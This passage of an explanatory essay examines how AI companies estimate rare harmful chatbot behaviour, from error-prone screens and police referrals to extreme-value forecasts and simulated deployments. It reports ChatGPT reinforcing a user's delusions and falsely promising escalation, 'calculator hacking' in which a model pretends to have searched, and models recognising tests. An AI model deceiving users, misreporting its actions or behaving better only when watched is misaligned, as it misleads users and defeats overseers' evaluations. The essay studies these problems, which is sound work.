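Chance in drawing the sample is a minor source of error here. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of a million users would include about 700 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% of its value. Wrong labels matter far more. If f is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of unaffected users whom the screen wrongly flags, then

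share flagged = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (recall − f)

The table applies this to an invented screen that flags 0.07% of 800 million users and has 80% recall.

| Unaffected users wrongly flagged | True rate | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0875% | 700,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 400,000 |
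| 5 in 10,000 | 0.025% | 200,000 |

Even a screen that is right about 99.95% of unaffected users would make the problem look almost three times as common as it is if its errors were ignored. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its figures for such errors. It does say that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

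Some of these errors matter less when a company compares two periods. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. If its screen missed the same share of bad responses before and after the update, the misses would cancel out. But the comparison requires the same screen and definitions in both periods, and OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable because its tools keep changing.

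OpenAI also tests its models on conversations picked for their high chance of producing a bad answer. GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide. Because the conversations were picked this way, we can't apply the 9% failure rate to the 1.2 million people in the table.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has disclosed more about its methods in a study of a related problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how often they had "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

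A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe". It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

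Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as Claude agreeing that a government plot was real, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, for example someone in acute crisis. Signs that a distorted belief had taken hold appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

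The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of a medical emergency, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's behaviour could mislead someone.

The 95% range for distorted beliefs that took hold is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so the published rates are probably about a tenth too low for that reason alone. The second stage is harder to assess because its accuracy was reported loosely: more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the model rated one moderate case in ten as severe, about half of the conversations it rated "severe"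 would be moderate.

An overall rate also depends on what people use the product for. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. A chatbot's overall rate could therefore rise because more people were asking about their private lives, even if its answers had not changed. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had given feedback, but they do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

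The study was not designed to find dangerous people. Its first stage filtered out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, and the study rated each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person's chats over several weeks.

### One hundred attackers among a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A random sample of a million users would probably miss all 100, so the company screens everyone. Its screen is unusually accurate, flagging 99 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the other users.

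The screen still flags about 100,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

99 ÷ (99 + 100,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000

An equally accurate screen for signs of suicidal planning would do far better, entirely because those signs are more common. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, 1.5 million of a billion users would show them. The screen would correctly flag 1,485,000 of these users and again wrongly flag about 100,000 people, so about 94% of its flags would be right. But most people with signs of suicidal planning will not attempt suicide that week, and finding those who will is again a search for rare cases.

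The next table shows how low the false-positive rate would have to be for attackers, if the screen still caught 99 of the 100.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | False alarms | Attackers among flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Better software can't always identify the dangerous conversations, because a novelist, a gamer and an attacker can all type the same request. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to see the person's other conversations or know something about their life.

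Reading 100,000 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take one person about eight working years. If the screen flagged that many new accounts every week, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they recognised 90% of the attackers and wrongly referred one in 100 of the innocent users, the police would receive about 89 real cases and 1,000 false ones, so about one referral in 12 would be real.

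### Tumbler Ridge

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 shows that a company can find a dangerous conversation and still not report it. Months earlier, OpenAI's moderation tools had flagged the suspected shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which described gun violence. According to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*, the company considered reporting the user to the police but decided against it, citing its established process. Some staff wanted to report the user, but the company's leaders held back, according to *OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Davis, 2026).

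A bigger sample or a more sensitive screen would have made no difference, because OpenAI's staff already had the conversations in front of them. Similarly, Qualcomm's lawyers found 21 damaging emails on an engineer's laptop but decided that no one had requested them.

OpenAI has said that a small team reviews users who seem to be planning to harm others and may refer a case to the police if it involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". A conversation that describes violence but gives no date, place or victim might well not meet that standard, however alarming it is.

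To judge whether OpenAI's decision not to call the police was reasonable at the time, one would need to know how many other users had written similar things and done nothing. If there were 20, reporting all of them would have been worth it for a chance to prevent a shooting. If there were 20,000, any rule that covered this user would have meant reporting nearly 20,000 harmless people to the police.

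In another case, the warning signs apparently reached nobody who could help. In May 2025 ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, and kept this up for nearly a month. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed more than a million words of the episode with Brooks's permission. He found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. He told Fortune (2025) that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

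Brooks also complained to OpenAI and described the harm to his mental health. Support staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for review, which Adler counts among its false promises.

User reports can serve as a second check, but only if someone reads them. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl and reported ChatGPT's 20 most harmful replies to OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Alerts to parents can also fail, as Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

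Each of these cases broke down at a different step, and the chance of preventing an attack depends on all of them:

chance of prevention = chance of a flag × chance that reviewers act on it × chance that the response works

With invented values of 99%, 50% and 50%, the result is about 25%. A perfect screen would raise it by only a quarter of a percentage point, while reviewers who always decided correctly would double it.

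### More than 200 police referrals in three months

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or a little over two a day. The post did not break the number down by outcome or place, or say how many accounts OpenAI had banned, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, which Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) highlights too.

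Without those details, readers can learn very little from the number. If 150 of the referrals led the police to someone with a real plan, OpenAI's reviewers are very good at spotting danger and should probably refer more people, but if only two did, almost everyone they reported was harmless. An increase in the next quarter could mean more danger, more users, better screening or a lower threshold.

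OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The report would be most useful if it included the number of users flagged, how many of them a person reviewed, how long that took and what the police found. OpenAI could also estimate how many attackers it missed by checking, after each widely reported attack, whether the attacker had an account, whether the screen flagged it and what the reviewers decided. There would be few such cases, and attackers who never used ChatGPT would not count, but the examples would be real rather than planted.

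Review speed is especially important. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of messages and "cannot keep up". Even a small staff shortage can cause long delays. If 1,000 cases arrive every day and the team can read 900, the backlog reaches 10,000 after 100 days, and a new case waits about 11 days if the team reads them in order. Reading the most alarming cases first would help, but a dangerous case could still be among those that wait longest if the software ranked it too low.

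Some of the measures in OpenAI's October post do not need a human reviewer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. In *ChatGPT teen safety*, Constantin (2026) adds that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even those who show no sign of violent intent. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

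Automatic measures suit uncertain cases because a mistake usually does the user little harm. Ending 100,000 harmless chats would annoy many people, but mistakenly sending the police to as many homes would be intolerable. However, a determined person can move to another chatbot, where OpenAI can't see their conversations.

### The case against reporting more people

After a case like Tumbler Ridge, there is pressure to report people on weaker evidence. The civil-liberties objection begins with false alarms. A company employee reads a transcript and sends the police to a user's home without a court's approval or hearing the user's side. The user may have been writing a thriller. If they were in a mental health crisis, a visit from armed officers could make it worse. Governments could also use this channel to find dissidents.

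Lower thresholds might even make the screen less effective. People who expect a confession to reach the police may stop confiding in ChatGPT, and anyone with a real plan has the strongest reason to keep quiet. The company would then have fewer chances to talk someone down or point them to help.

In the same description of its rule, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. The number of cases also supports that decision, since reporting everyone who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning would have meant about 1.2 million referrals a week.

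Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal details, to help improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors reportedly do this work (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). These contractors are not looking for attackers, but a larger safety team would also expose more private conversations to strangers.

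The argument on the other side is that the possible victims of an attack never agreed to bear the risk. If p is the chance that a flagged user is a real attacker, a referral is worthwhile when

p × harm it would prevent > (1 − p) × harm of a false referral

If one referral in 12 is a real case, the harm prevented must be more than 11 times the harm of a mistaken referral. Stopping a mass shooting easily meets that requirement, even after allowing for the chance that the police can do nothing. If only one in 1,000 is real, the harm prevented must be about 1,000 times as great. Some people would accept that many mistaken referrals to prevent a massacre, but others would not want the police to question 1,000 innocent people about their private conversations.

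The requirement that a threat be imminent is the weakest part of OpenAI's rule. A credible plan for next month is as dangerous as one for tomorrow, and investigators have more time to act on it. OpenAI could drop that requirement and still insist on strong evidence, such as a named target or steps to obtain a weapon. It would then refer more people to the police, but far fewer than if it reported everyone who wrote about violence.

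### Looking for failures that nobody has defined

A screen for violence or suicidal planning finds only what its designers thought to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when this began happening, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore did not see how common the disturbing conversations were.

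OpenAI screens users' reactions to try to find kinds of misbehaviour it has not yet defined. Sheahan (2026) explains in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that a reasoning model picks out past conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. Models then group similar cases to reveal patterns.

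In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and then insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, and the user waited for hours for something it could not do. A third user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The instruction was ambiguous, and ChatGPT guessed at its meaning and wrote code that deleted entire rows, so the user lost all the data.

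The method also found known problems without instructions on what to look for, including differences between models that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o's. Newer models were better at the task. In a test with both good and bad behaviour, GPT-5 found real problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models.

ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Looking for worsening mood therefore helps find violations, but most of them are in other conversations. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and ChatGPT breaks a rule in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. The conversations with worsening mood would then contain only about a tenth of all violations.

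Finding a tenth of the cases can be enough to discover new kinds of failure, because a single clear example lets OpenAI define the problem, build a screen for it and estimate how common it is. Discovery also depends partly on luck. The model detected one possible romance scam only because the user's messages asking another person for money sounded distressed.

The search covers only people whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It is also poorly suited to finding failures that users enjoy. In Anthropic's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval from users than average. Someone whose chatbot keeps confirming that they have a special mission may feel better and better for weeks. A search for very long conversations in which the user becomes steadily more excited would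 be more likely to find that person, but would also flag many people who were just enjoying a project.

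## Forecasting failures at billions of queries from a few thousand tests

The searches described so far look for failures that have already happened. Before releasing a model, a company has to judge whether it will give a dangerous answer in the next few billion queries, usually after testing it on only a few hundred or a few thousand. Engineers who build computers for aircraft and power stations have long had the same problem, and two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot solve it. Some AI researchers hope to do better by measuring how close the model came to failing each test.

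### A million years of testing

A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

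Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer can conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the engineer knows nothing else about it, then

chance of running another t hours without failing = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand without failure, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of testing without failure.

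Self-driving cars have an easier target, since American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The calculation applies the zero-finding bound to miles instead of records. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and kill about 96 people.

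In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would probably consist of customers' cars, so most of the evidence meant to justify the release would arrive after it.

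### Three billion clean tests

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most once in a billion queries, a company would need about three billion test queries without a failure. This is more practical than a million years of flight testing, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The tests would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each, or $30 billion for long tasks at $10 each.

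In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts about such tests are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that grades the results is correct. In three billion tests, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a million would produce 3,000 false alarms, few enough for people to read. But if it missed half of all failures, three billion clean results would only rule out failure rates above two in a billion. If it always missed one kind of failure, the results would provide no evidence about that kind.

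Even a bound of one failure per billion queries would allow a service that answers two billion queries a day to fail twice a day on average.

### How close a test came to failing

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. A test that records one answer per query will probably count that query as safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. In this example, that probability is 1 in 1,000.

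Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced something harmful at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

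Another model judged these answers, but its false alarms probably explain little of the increase. If it flagged even one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of the requests would appear to draw a harmful answer from any model, far more than the 17.9% for Olmo.

### Drawing a line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of queries. Most of the danger usually comes from a few very risky queries, and a larger set will contain riskier ones. They estimate how quickly the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

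It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. The two logarithms spread out probabilities that would otherwise all sit very close to zero. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

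ln(share of queries with a score above s) ≈ a × s + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, it finds the score that only one query in n should exceed and converts that score back into a probability.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the scores of all ten lie on a straight line.

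| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tenth riskiest of the 1,000 tested |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 | Riskiest of the 1,000 tested |
| 10,000 | −1.24 | 3% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.55 | 18% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 42% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by 0.69, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability. If the company had sampled one answer to each of its 1,000 queries, it would have had about a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. From the line, it can forecast that a million queries will probably include one that fails almost half the time.

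The forecast depends heavily on those ten scores. If the riskiest query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the ten scores still lay on a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 18% to under 2%.

The same line can predict how many queries will exceed a given level of risk, or the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

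This chance can be high even if no query is especially risky. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries per substance, each designed to extract particular information. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the true value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models.

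The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, which matters because an underestimate could falsely reassure a developer. A log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even a large factor could mean a small difference in absolute risk.

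The method did better at predicting how common risky queries would be. When no test query exceeded a chosen threshold, its forecast of the share of queries in a larger set that would exceed it was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the log-normal method's forecast was wrong by a factor of thousands.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence of instructions. Researchers can calculate this from the model's word probabilities in a single pass, without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time.

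The researchers also tested their method on ordinary instructions from businesses. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, which set up a model for a particular job, and the researchers measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

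### Measuring very small probabilities

The extrapolation is only as good as the elicitation probabilities that go into it, and measuring a one-in-a-million probability by sampling takes millions of answers. Wu and Hilton studied a narrower version of this problem in 2024. According to Jones and colleagues, the pair estimated how often a model would produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) when given artificial random prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates the probability of single tokens, and suggests using such estimates as inputs to the extreme-value forecast.

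Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of complete harmful answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (chance under the original model ÷ chance under the altered one)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure, as in a weighted sample of transcripts. This makes 500 answers from the altered model enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original model would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

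The method works only for people with access to a model's internal activity. It can also miss harmful answers that the original model sometimes gives but the altered one almost never does.

### When the line might bend

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extended the line to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it to a million times as many. They argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, since every tenfold increase covers the same distance.

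Butler and Finelli had tried a similar extrapolation with ordinary software. As programmers removed six bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after they removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could check whether the trend continued that far. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a model accurate for moderate failure rates is also accurate for extremely low ones.

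The line could give wrong forecasts for AI if the rarest failures have a different cause from the more common ones. Suppose one query in a million contains an odd phrase that makes a model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in 1,000 of including the phrase, and without it the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. A billion real queries would include the phrase about 1,000 times.

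Real users' queries may also differ from the testers'. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, so their results don't show how well the method forecasts failures when people adapt their requests to get past a new model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

Grader errors are especially damaging when only ten scores determine the forecast. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of the answers to each of ten harmless queries, and every other query scores lower, those ten will determine the whole line. Missed failures are harder to notice. For example, a check for one specific sentence overlooks the same instructions in different words.

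### Comparing predictions with real ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has compared a simpler kind of forecast with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. A grader then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model was released, they used the same grader on its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

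This method does not extrapolate to failures rarer than those in the sample, so it does not test the extreme-value forecast. But it does show how much can go wrong even with realistic queries and fairly common failures.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true number was 10. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

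Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. They suspect the main difference was that the simulation generated replies through different software, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking from an earlier model and was measuring it, so a rarer failure that nobody had seen before could be much harder to predict.

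Using real conversations also largely solves the problem that models can often recognise a test. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of the simulated or real conversations. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, conventional evaluations will underestimate how often it fails, and so will an extreme-value forecast based on them.

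OpenAI says the simulation in its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they add that this would miss a danger that comes from a new ability if no old conversation triggers it.

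*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of using the simulation for rare events. It introduces RARETRAP, a method that estimates how likely prompts are to cause a behaviour and describes the prompts that cause the most severe cases. The method doesn't need access to a model's internals, so outside testers could use it on a commercial model.

### Evidence from how a system is built

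If tests can't establish a very low failure rate, the remaining confidence has to come from another source. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if an engineer tests a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million, the engineer essentially has to believe this before the test begins. They then examine what could justify such a prior belief.

A developer's track record helps less than one might expect. If all n products built with a method have been successful, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be is

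(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. This estimate is optimistic if the new product differs from the old ones, as a more capable AI model usually does.

Backup systems can help much more, though shared mistakes reduce the benefit. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every decision, and each makes a mistake once in a million inputs. If their mistakes are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Knight and Leveson found far more shared mistakes than there would be if the mistakes were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

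An AI model with a safety filter has the same weakness. Suppose the model gives dangerous instructions in one attempt out of 10,000, and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If those failures were independent, an attacker would succeed once in 10 million attempts. But if half of the requests that elicit dangerous instructions also produce answers that the filter misses, the attacker succeeds once in 20,000. A company therefore has to test the model and filter together, which again means testing for a very rare event.

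A better use of design is to reduce what the complicated part of a system has to get right. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate subsystems that are simple enough to analyse. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers must never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. A plant that must be safer than that needs other protection too. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that mathematical proofs of safety are practical only for systems designed with such proofs in mind, with few interacting parts.

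Engineers could remove an AI agent's network connection instead of estimating how often the agent would misuse it. They can check directly that the connection is gone, and the result does not depend on how the agent responds to billions of possible queries. They must check the real machine, because a proof covers only a description of a system. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, internet access was available even though the instructions stated otherwise.

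The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose dangerous output may be only text. No simple device can recognise every harmful answer, and a filter that understands language is itself complicated software that needs testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries a different design, in which developers fine-tune an agent so that the extreme-value method can forecast its worst behaviour from a small set of tasks. This could make the forecasts more trustworthy, but the failures would not necessarily be rare.

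In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini explain that how reliable engineers can show a system to be depends on the system and the available evidence. They note that a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system are very different from air traffic control. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, the honest choices are to use the system with limited confidence in its safety, accept a weaker requirement, or not use it. They regard accepting a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their tests can prove.
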